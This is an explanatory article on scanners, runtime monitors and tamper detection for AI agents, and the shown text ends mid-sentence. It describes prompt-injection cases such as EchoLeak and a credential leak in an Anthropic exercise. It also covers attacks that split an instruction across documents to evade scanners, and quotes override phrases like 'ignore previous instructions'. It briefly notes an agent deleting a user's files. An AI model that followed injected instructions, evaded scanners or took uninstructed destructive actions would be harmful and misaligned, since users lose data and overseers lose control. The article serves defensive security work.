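# Runtime protection, threat scanning and tamper detection for AI applications and agents

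## AI applications, agents and the controls proposed for them

Runtime protection, threat scanning and tamper detection are technical controls that developers place around software built on AI models. An AI application is a program that sends text or other data to an AI model and uses the output. If the model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools over many steps, the application is an agent. AI applications often take in text from strangers, and agents can also change other systems by sending mail, editing files, buying goods and running code.

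Developers add controls outside the model because they cannot inspect a model the way they inspect ordinary code. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) describe the differences in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to the US government from the think tank Center for a New American Security. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, and the same input can produce different outputs, so nobody can specify or test that behaviour exhaustively. Engineers cannot trace a failure to a particular line of code. A compromised agent may produce output that is only subtly wrong. Retraining may reduce a weakness, but it is hard to confirm that it has gone.

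### An email assistant and its parts

An AI assistant might read a user's inbox, search the web and send messages. A user could ask it to answer this morning's invitations and find out when the conference in Lyon starts. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, does everything else. It gives the model context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Many documents call this program scaffolding.

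The harness first assembles text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "ask the user before writing to anyone outside the company". The harness then adds the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. The model produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a function, which here fetches the morning's messages. The harness runs the function, adds the messages to the text, and has the model process all of it again. Emails, web pages and documents that enter the text this way are called retrieved content. The model makes another tool call to search the web for the conference, and a last one to send a reply, filling in the address, subject line and body.

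*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Sending mail is execution and searching is retrieval, although even a search passes the query to an outside company.

The developer does not have to write every tool. The search function might run on another firm's server, which the harness reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. The assistant may also have a memory, where the harness stores notes (such as "prefers short replies") to give the model in later sessions. The harness keeps a log of requests, tool calls and results.

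The main weakness of this design is that the developer's rules, the user's request, a tool's description, an old note and a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and any of them can influence what it does next. Kim and colleagues point out that in traditional software, programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where data can go. Inside an agent, data can flow from any input to any output.

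A chatbot has the same weakness, but the consequences are smaller. People have to read a chatbot's answer to get any value from it, so they provide some oversight just by using it, whereas the email assistant may take a dozen steps before its user looks. An agent's setup matters as much as its model, and Hayum and colleagues argue that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. An assistant that reads only colleagues' mail and saves its replies as drafts is much safer than one that browses the open web and sends replies immediately.

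### What can go wrong at each part

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when it arrives with the user's own input, for example in a paragraph the user copied from elsewhere and pasted into the request. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a convincing scam letter. The two overlap, but an injected instruction does not always have to overcome the model's refusals, because it may ask for something ordinary, like forwarding a message, that the assistant should do if the user asked for it.

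Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads while working. The attacker does not need access to the assistant, only the user's email address or a web page that the assistant is likely to visit. Kim and colleagues describe a case called EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email caused an assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Even an assistant with no permission to send email can leak data if the harness automatically loads web addresses in the model's answer, because those addresses can contain private information. Attackers can also plant false data that contains no instruction, such as the wrong account number on an invoice.

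An agent's components can also be a source of attack. An outside tool server may supply a description that contains hostile instructions, or run hostile code behind an innocent description. In its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, cited malicious "skills" (add-on packages for agents) that the security firm Koi found in ClawHub, an open marketplace. The model itself may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or pattern switches on. The foundation noted in the same filing that US federal agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractor documents, any of which could carry such a trigger.

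A component that was sound when it was approved can change later. Somebody with access to the server might edit the system prompt or the assistant's list of approved contacts. An injected instruction can also get into the assistant's memory and keep working for as long as the stored notes exist. Altering the log may corrupt the only evidence of what an agent did, because the agent may take different steps each time it runs and investigators cannot count on rerunning the task to find out.

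An agent can also cause harm without being attacked. Hayum and colleagues cite one that deleted all the files on a user's hard drive after misunderstanding an instruction. Similarly, the email assistant could empty the whole archive when asked to clear out old newsletters. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. An accidental deletion counts only if it also compromises one of those policies, controls or measures.

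### Scanners, runtime monitors and tamper detection

Each of the three kinds of control settles a different question.

A scanner checks whether content or a file is harmful before the application uses it, then passes, flags or blocks it. Many sources call scanners guardrails. In the email assistant, one scanner might check every incoming message before it reaches the model, and another might check a new tool before anyone installs it.

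A runtime monitor observes an agent's actions as they happen and checks whether each one is allowed. A monitor enforces if it can also stop the action, which requires an enforcement point, a place in the system where a control can allow or refuse the action. For an agent that sends email, the natural enforcement point is in the harness, between the model's tool call and the function that sends the message.

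Tamper detection checks whether something has changed without authorization since the developer approved it, by comparing it with a trusted reference.

Scanners and monitors can raise false alarms, by flagging harmless items or actions, and can miss real attacks or harmful actions. Better engineering reduces both errors, but Kim and colleagues attribute false alarms mainly to the unclear boundary between safe and unsafe content. For example, a colleague's email saying "please forward the slides to Anna" puts an instruction inside retrieved content, just as an injection would, but handling such requests is an email assistant's ordinary work. How much these errors matter in practice depends on how rare attacks are.

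Tamper detection relies mostly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which in practice changes whenever the data change. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A hash alone detects tampering only while the stored hash is safe, because an intruder who can replace both the file and its hash will pass the check. To forge a signature, the intruder would also need the secret key.

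The need for all three kinds shows in cases that only one of them catches:

- **Only the scanner.** The user asks for a summary of the inbox. One message contains a hidden instruction to list a fraudster's telephone number as the bank's. Reading mail and displaying a summary are both permitted, so the monitor has nothing to refuse, and every approved file is intact. A scanner that recognises the hidden instruction can remove the message first.
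- **Only the runtime monitor.** The assistant misreads the request about newsletters and issues a call to delete 9,000 messages. No text in the exchange is malicious and no component has changed. A rule that holds any deletion of more than 50 messages until the user confirms it stops the call.
- **Only tamper detection.** An intruder adds one address to the file of approved contacts. The line looks like any other line, so a scanner passes it, and the monitor, which consults that very file, now allows mail to the intruder. Comparing the file with its signed version exposes the change.

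These cases depend on the controls being set up as described, and each control has an obvious limitation. A tool that was already malicious when the developer approved it will pass every later tamper check. Memory is hard to check for tampering because it is supposed to change, which leaves no single approved version to compare it against.

The controls also back one another up. Hayum and colleagues give an example close to the assistant described here. A developer has the agent decide on its steps before it reads anything untrusted: read Bob's email, write "I'll be at the meeting", and send the reply to Bob. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to send the reply to a different address, together with the user's calendar. The agent keeps to its steps, but it has to take Bob's address from the email, and the injection leads it to take the attacker's instead. Ordinary code then looks for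 the address in a list of approved contacts, fails to find it and blocks the message. This check can prevent a leak even when a scanner has missed the injection. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must write correct and complete rules, and that a corrupted piece of free text, like the false telephone number above, may break no rule that a program can test.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Kim and colleagues use "runtime protection" for any security enforcement while an agent is running, including input and output checks, tracking data as it moves through the system, monitoring, and human approval. A product sold as a guardrail may therefore be a scanner, a monitor or both, so a buyer has to ask what it examines and whether it can stop anything.

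### What companies and researchers told the US government

Security vendors, AI developers, cloud companies and academic groups have all proposed such controls. The widest public collection of their views came from a request by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January, with responses due by 9 March. The request covered only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excluded plain chatbots.

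The request grouped the new risks into hostile data that reaches a model during training or use, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that still cause harm, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It asked about controls in the model and the surrounding system, oversight by people, and how mature each was. It also asked how far operators can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. This matters for the email assistant because a sent message can't be taken back, although a deleted one may be restored from a backup.

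More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, put the number of substantive filings at over 80. The most common position, by their reading, was that NIST should only extend its existing security frameworks to agents. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position. Filers broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that a model's own resistance to it is not enough. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Filers most often recommended combining minimal permissions, isolation of the agent from other systems, and control at runtime. They called monitoring essential but said that logging standards are underdeveloped.

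Such agreement among filers is weak evidence that a control works, because many of them sell what they recommend. Okta, an identity company, wants every agent to have its own digital identity, and Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, stresses monitoring. The filings are better evidence of what practitioners worry about and where they disagree.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NIST that static policies are hard to enforce because agents switch between tools, and that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control by rules. But a rule about who may receive mail can be enforced without predicting what the model will do, because it applies to whatever call the model produces. BSA's objection has more force for an agent with hundreds of tools, where no one can foresee which harmless steps will combine to cause harm.

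The filers disagreed on a technical point about isolation. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of separation, because containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. Several companies proposed rival identity schemes, each offering its own as the foundation for everyone else. Most filers wanted people to approve consequential actions, and Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint. Hayum and colleagues were warier about approval because they think an agent that takes 50 actions and shows a person three of them provides only an illusion of oversight.

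Record-keeping also caused conflict, because investigators need records but many business customers pay for arrangements under which an AI provider stores nothing. Hayum and colleagues suggested a voluntary minimum retention period, for example 30 days, for data about an agent's behaviour, with tight limits on who may see it.

Trade associations pressed hardest on the form of any guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. TechNet, another industry group, feared that early mandates would lock in methods before the field knows which work best. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a voluntary NIST standard would stay optional in practice, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require it. They also note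 that a standard built around one company's design would give that company a lasting advantage. The App Association asked NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a large cloud company.

Anthropic and Microsoft said that the definitions in existing federal rules and guidance on security incidents do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST has begun to address this gap. It held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, lists an update of the agency's incident-response guide as future work. The October definition of a control incident covers part of this gap.

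In May, NIST published its own account of the filings as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and work on standards.

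### NIST's control overlays

A set of control overlays, which NIST had begun developing before it asked for comments, would most directly answer the request for implementation guidance. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, Special Publication 800-53, and an overlay adapts it to one technology or setting. According to NIST, this involves selecting controls, modifying them, filling in values that the catalogue leaves open and adding advice on how to apply them. An overlay for agents would be voluntary. It could, for example, spell out what the general principle of minimal permissions means for an assistant that can both read mail from strangers and send mail.

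In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays, which cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. It planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it instead released the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which sketches the proposed contents of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

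No overlay for agents has followed. At the start of December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and that outline. The main change was the project's new name, which NIST adopted in October after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

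Other NIST work on agents has moved faster. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a new index of attacks on agents and a discussion of countermeasures, and invited comments until 18 December. The taxonomy gives developers common names for attacks but does not specify which controls the maker of an email assistant should install or how strictly to set them. Until an agent overlay appears, developers have to adapt the general catalogue on their own.

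## Scanning what goes into and comes out of a model

Developers scanning an email assistant's traffic must decide what the scanner looks for, how it classifies the text and where in the flow of text it runs. The first choice causes the most confusion, because many products combine two different jobs under the name "guardrail".

### Harmful content and hostile instructions

Moderation checks whether content is harmful, for example whether it threatens someone or explains how to make a weapon. Injection detection checks whether text meant only as data contains instructions for the model. An abusive email from a customer is harmful, but it contains no instructions for the assistant, and the user may well need a summary of it. The sentence "add this address to the weekly report" is harmless in itself, but in a stranger's email it may be an attack.

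*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives a workable definition of an injection: text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. A line telling guests to bring a laptop to a workshop reads like an injection but isn't one, because it addresses a human reader. Scanners need the user's request to apply this definition, and many never receive it.

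Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, has a separate prompt for each job. The first has a small model classify whether content refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities. The second has it decide whether a tool's output contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant, override its system prompt or cause actions the user did not request. The line about the weekly report would pass the first check, and the abusive email would pass the second.

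In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) say that existing classifiers often label toxic content as a jailbreak. They also found a harmless request that a public test set had labelled a jailbreak. The request asked for help translating a historical novel and ended with a phrase about overriding all previous requests. Their most elaborate model scores jailbreaks and injections separately, so that developers can treat them differently.

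Meta uses separate products for content moderation and attack detection. Llama Guard 4 moderates prompts and responses, while the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 looks for injections and jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 responds mainly to the wording of an attack. In a small trial in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), it flagged all three texts written in an overt jailbreak style, but none of the five sample payloads or 19 bundles of test material. A scanner like this cannot replace a policy on which data an agent may release.

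### Four ways to reach a verdict

**Pattern rules** are the simplest kind of scanner. A developer specifies an exact string, such as "ignore previous instructions", or a shape of text, such as 16 digits in groups of four, and a program reports every match. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor. The same text always gets the same result, and the developer can see which rule produced it. Pattern rules work well for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers and access keys, but a paraphrased or translated instruction will get past them.

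**Small trained classifiers** turn text into a score. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, a language model built to represent text instead of writing it, converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The program then combines these lists into a single list *h*, in the simplest designs by averaging them. A final layer calculates

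*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are numbers fixed during training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The scanner flags the text if *s* exceeds a threshold. To train the classifier, developers supply labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the labels. A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms.

Datta and Rajasekar's basic model follows this design and has about 395 million parameters. They report that their models run quickly even without a graphics processor. Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites Meta's timings for a 512-token text on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which are 92.4 milliseconds for the larger version and 19.3 milliseconds for the smaller one.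 If an assistant checked 40 emails of that length one after another, the larger version would add 3.7 seconds and the smaller one 0.8 seconds.

These classifiers accept only a limited amount of text at a time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined 15 of them, whose limits ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so they have to scan a long document in pieces. They also work best on text in the same form as their training examples. For example, one of them, PIGuard, gave the highest possible injection score to a tool result whose only message was "Password updated."

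**Language models as judges** take a written policy and a text, and write a verdict. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this. In Mozilla.ai's implementation, documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons about the text and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A developer can change what the judge looks for by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed, but it has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better.

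Llama Guard 4 is also in this family, although it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It has 12 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

Much of a judge's overhead comes from writing its answer. A model can process a whole prompt at once but must write its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the overhead of its scanners in tokens. The input classifier processed the full prompt and wrote one token. The output classifier wrote none, because an extra layer produced the score directly. A judge that reasons before answering writes many more. OpenAI's Guardrails check takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 5.9 seconds with GPT-5 mini, which is a long wait at every step of a 12-step task.

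**Activation classifiers**, usually called probes, avoid most of this cost by reusing work that the main model has already done. As a model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. The operator copies them from one layer and feeds them to a very small classifier, which then needs no encoder of its own. The simplest probe averages over all *n* tokens:

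score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* and *w* is a list of trained weights.

Averaging scores across all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long input. A 20-token passage in a 10,000-token document contributes only 0.2% of the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and one of their remedies was to use the highest token score instead of the average. But at Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a single token with an unusually high score could get a whole exchange flagged, so they averaged scores over a short sliding window. Another DeepMind design combines the two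 methods by averaging the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest average.

Probes are hard for most developers to use because they require access to the model's internals and each model needs its own probe. A company that builds an email assistant on another firm's model cannot add one and has to rely on whatever the provider runs.

### Combining cheap and expensive scanners

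AI companies reduce costs by running a cheap scanner on everything and a better one on whatever looks suspicious. In Google DeepMind's version, the cheap scanner is a probe with two thresholds. Scores below the lower threshold count as harmless, scores above the upper one count as harmful, and only the cases in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than with Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

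Anthropic's first stage cannot refuse an exchange, only pass it to the second stage, so it can tolerate many false alarms. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second, which received around 10% of traffic. The first still accounted for 77% of the total computation because it had to process every exchange, which is why replacing it with a probe saved so much. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run its model, and that Anthropic puts the figure for the new system at roughly 1%.

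This arrangement saves resources, but the better scanner never examines an attack that the first one missed. Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that companies ration screening only because graphics processors handle short checks inefficiently. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are designing a chip for such checks, which nobody has yet manufactured. Faster hardware would let a developer run a strong scanner on everything, but it would not supply information that the scanner lacks, such as who wrote a sentence.

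### Where a scanner sits

| Position | What a scanner can catch there | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Jailbreaks, requests for harmful material, injections in pasted text | Orders that arrive later in an email or web page |
| Retrieved content or tool result | Indirect injections, before they reach the model | Harmful requests from the user |
| Model's output | Harmful text, leaked secrets and unsafe code, whatever caused them | Damage from actions the agent has already taken |

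The right place to scan depends on whom the developer distrusts. Anthropic's guide distinguishes applications whose users may be hostile from those whose users are trusted but whose content comes from strangers. A public chatbot falls mainly into the first group, and the email assistant into the second. For tool results, the guide recommends that the harness run the tool, pass the raw result to a small model, and give the result to the main model only if the small model detects no injection.

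This check has to happen before the model acts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Scanning text alone may not be enough, because a web page can also carry instructions in images. Anthropic's browser classifiers scan for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus.

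Developers also have to choose what happens after a scanner flags something. The Prompt Guard 2 setup in *RAISED* (2026) replaces the entire tool result with a notice that data has been omitted. If the flag was wrong, the user loses a genuine email. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder response that Anthropic chose for its coding agent. A probe checks files, web pages and other tool results, and if one looks suspicious, the system adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. A false alarm then does little harm, but the protection depends on the model following the warning. Anthropic therefore has a separate classifier judge the agent's actions.

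Scanning output involves a trade-off with speed, because most applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks, examines the answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default. Larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait before the first words appear. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard instead classifies every token as the model produces it.

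An output scanner can also fail because it lacks context. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to dangerous chemicals by innocent names, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that received only the answer. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then each part of the answer together with the prompt. With it, human testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run until the cascade reduced this.

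OpenAI has used a similar two-stage check against biological misuse of its GPT-5 reasoning models, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. A fast classifier identifies the topic, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers' agents use tools. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes this monitoring as asynchronous, meaning it runs alongside the work and raises alerts. This adds no delay, but an agent may already have taken an action, such as sending an email, before the alert arrives.

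### Secrets, personal data and code

Pattern rules are most useful on output, since many secrets have a recognisable format. The *Guards* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a small open-source library, lists separate output filters for secrets and personal data. Such a filter can replace an access key with a placeholder before the text leaves the application. A developer who knows which secrets the application holds can also search for those exact strings, but the search will miss a key that the model has encoded or split up.

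Personal data is harder to filter because names and medical details have no fixed format, and because whether to let the data through depends on who will receive it. A user's telephone number belongs in a message to her dentist but perhaps not in a reply to a stranger. A filter that removes every telephone number would make the assistant useless for arranging appointments.

OpenAI's Guardrails library has a check that uses the user's request to supply some of this context. A language model compares the user's goal with each tool call before it runs and with each result after it comes back. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives the example of a user who wants to know the weather in Tokyo. A call that transfers money would fail the check, and so would a weather report that included the user's bank balance. The model returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a call or result doesn't match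 the goal, and in OpenAI's sample configuration the check stops the agent at 0.7. The check is not supposed to flag an action just because it is a poor way of reaching the goal.

This check looks for the effects of an injection rather than its wording, so it is hard to evade by paraphrase, but it only works if those effects stand out from what the user requested. It would probably miss the fraudster's telephone number in the inbox summary described earlier, because every call and result there is related to the request. It is also likely to work poorly on vague requests such as "deal with my email", which could justify almost anything the assistant does with a message.

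The Hacker News (2025) reported that LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of scanners for agents, combines three components. Prompt Guard 2 looks for injections and jailbreaks, and Agent Alignment Checks examines the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. Code requires a different method, so the third component, CodeShield, performs static analysis, which means examining the code an agent writes without running it. Static analysis can find known dangerous patterns, such as code that inserts a stranger's text directly into a database command. It is much less useful against a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder. The abstract of Meta's paper *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents the system as a final layer of defence, needed because no deterministic solution exists.

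### Three difficult cases

Suppose an assistant's user subscribes to a security newsletter that prints the text of a recent injection attack as a warning. A pattern rule will match the quoted words, and a classifier trained on similar attacks will probably give them a high score. By Kale and Vishwanath's definition, flagging the newsletter is a false alarm, because it is meant to inform a human reader, not to instruct the agent. The probes they trained in the usual way flagged a median of 90% of harmless instructions addressed to people. Adding harmless look-alikes and attack-free conversations to the training data cut this to 33% in applications that were included in training.

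But the flag is partly reasonable, because a model may follow quoted instructions whatever the writer intended. After an internal exercise at Anthropic, staff posted a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. For the newsletter, warning the model is better than deleting the content, because the user can still get her summary.

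**A scanner needs context to recognise some attacks.** "Send the signed contract to this address" is an ordinary request from the user but a likely attack on a web page. A scanner that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. The developer has to tell the scanner where the text came from or what the user requested. Liu tried the second approach by giving two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. These models did worse than the best specialised detectors, but both were small models from 2024, and a stronger one might do better.

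Knowing where an instruction came from is not always enough to judge it. A user who asks the assistant to "do what Anna's email says" makes Anna's instructions part of the request. A trusted user can also deliver an attack unknowingly. In an Anthropic exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read access credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch when the user enters the instruction, and that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped.

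**An attacker can spread an instruction over several documents.** One email might define a term, a second might give an address, and a web page might supply the verb. None contains the complete instruction, so a scanner that examines each tool result separately, as in the Prompt Guard 2 setup above, may correctly pass all three and still let the attack through.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same weakness with jailbreaks that scattered a forbidden question through harmless material and had the model reassemble it. The exchange classifier often caught these attempts once the model began to answer, because the answer revealed the question. An agent, however, may act before it writes anything so revealing. The alternative is to scan everything the model has received each time a new document arrives. For ten documents of 2,000 tokens each, that means processing 110,000 tokens instead of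 20,000, unless the scanner can store and reuse its earlier work. The combined text also exceeds the input limits of most small classifiers.

A probe is better placed to recognise an instruction split into pieces, since the activations for the latest token already depend on all the text before it. Kale and Vishwanath's probes use the activations at the last token before the agent acts. However, drawing on all that text also gives a probe more irrelevant clues to pick up. In the usual test, seven simple measurements of text length and position in the conversation separated attacked moments from harmless ones almost as well as a probe did. Kale and Vishwanath revised their training data, which removed much of this reliance on irrelevant clues, but their attacks kept each instruction in one piece, so they did not establish whether a probe can recognise a split instruction.

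## How accurate scanners are and what their error rates mean in use

Researchers often measure a scanner's misses and false alarms on test sets in which about half the items are attacks. Attacks are far rarer in everyday use, so a scanner that does well in tests can still produce alerts that are nearly all false.

### Error rates and the threshold

Every scanned item falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are attacks that the scanner flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it passes. Three rates follow from these counts:

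detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that the scanner flags. The miss rate is the rest. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the scanner. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

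precision = *b* · *d* / (*b* · *d* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

A low miss rate doesn't show that a scanner's alerts are correct. A scanner that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero, but nearly all its alerts would be wrong. Even specialists confuse the miss rate with the share of alerts that are wrong. *PromptSleuth* (2025), a paper on an injection detector, infers from a low miss rate that almost every alert is correct.

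Adjusting a scanner's threshold to catch more attacks also makes it flag more harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured this for several detectors. One, built on the small language model DistilBERT, caught 96.3% of attacks when set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless text, and over 99% when set to flag 5%. In a million items, nearly all harmless, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting would catch about three more of every hundred attacks and add about 40,000 false alarms.

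### A million items a day

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 emails, web pages and tool results a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its scanner has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, a precision of 0.94%.

If the company cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% without missing more attacks, about 1,000 false alerts remain and about 9% of alerts are real. For half the alerts to be real, the scanner could flag only about one harmless item in 10,500. Catching more attacks barely improves precision, which would be 0.99% even if the scanner caught all 100 attacks but still had a 1% false positive rate.

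Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their own detectors. When one item in ten was an attack, their best detector had a precision of 89% and the DistilBERT detector had a precision of 81%. When one in a thousand was an attack, precision fell to 7% for the best detector and 4% for the DistilBERT detector.

### How rare injections are

The assumed base rate of 100 per million is higher than the rate researchers have found on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the example scanner's alerts would be real.

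The true figure could be higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections worded in other ways. It could also be lower, because site owners wrote many of the confirmed injections to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to identify bots, not to attack users. The pages were concentrated on only 285 sites, so an agent could go months without seeing an injection and then see dozens in an afternoon. The rate in email may differ too, because a criminal can send a message directly to a chosen victim instead of waiting for an agent to visit a page.

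These studies also give an idea of how many alerts are real in practice. Of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, 43% were injections, and the rest came from harmless material such as tutorials, documentation and news articles. When Google searched Common Crawl for injections, most of its first matches were also harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles. Google therefore added a check by its Gemini model, followed by human review.

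For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew on pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They collected about 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged and a sample that matched suspicious patterns. Three language models then voted on each page and confirmed only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, the vote would have confirmed only about one in ten of its flags.

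### Repeated attempts and combined scanners

A low miss rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a scanner misses 5% of attacks and someone makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

"Independent" means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is rarely true. Many scanners give the same text the same score every time, so sending a message 50 times works no better than sending it once. If a scanner always misses 5% of attack texts and always catches the other 95%, an attacker with a single text has a 5% chance of getting it through, however many times they send it.

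Tests of how often AI models obey injections show that repeated attempts can succeed far less often than they would if each attempt were independent. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.6% for one attempt and 4.8% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate for 100 would be about 45%. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. With independent attempts, at least one success in 200 tries would be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

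This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an attempt that fails once will often fail again. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the rate calculated by assuming that attempts are independent.

Independence matters just as much when a company combines scanners. Suppose it runs two, each with a 5% miss rate, and blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 5%. In between, the pair misses

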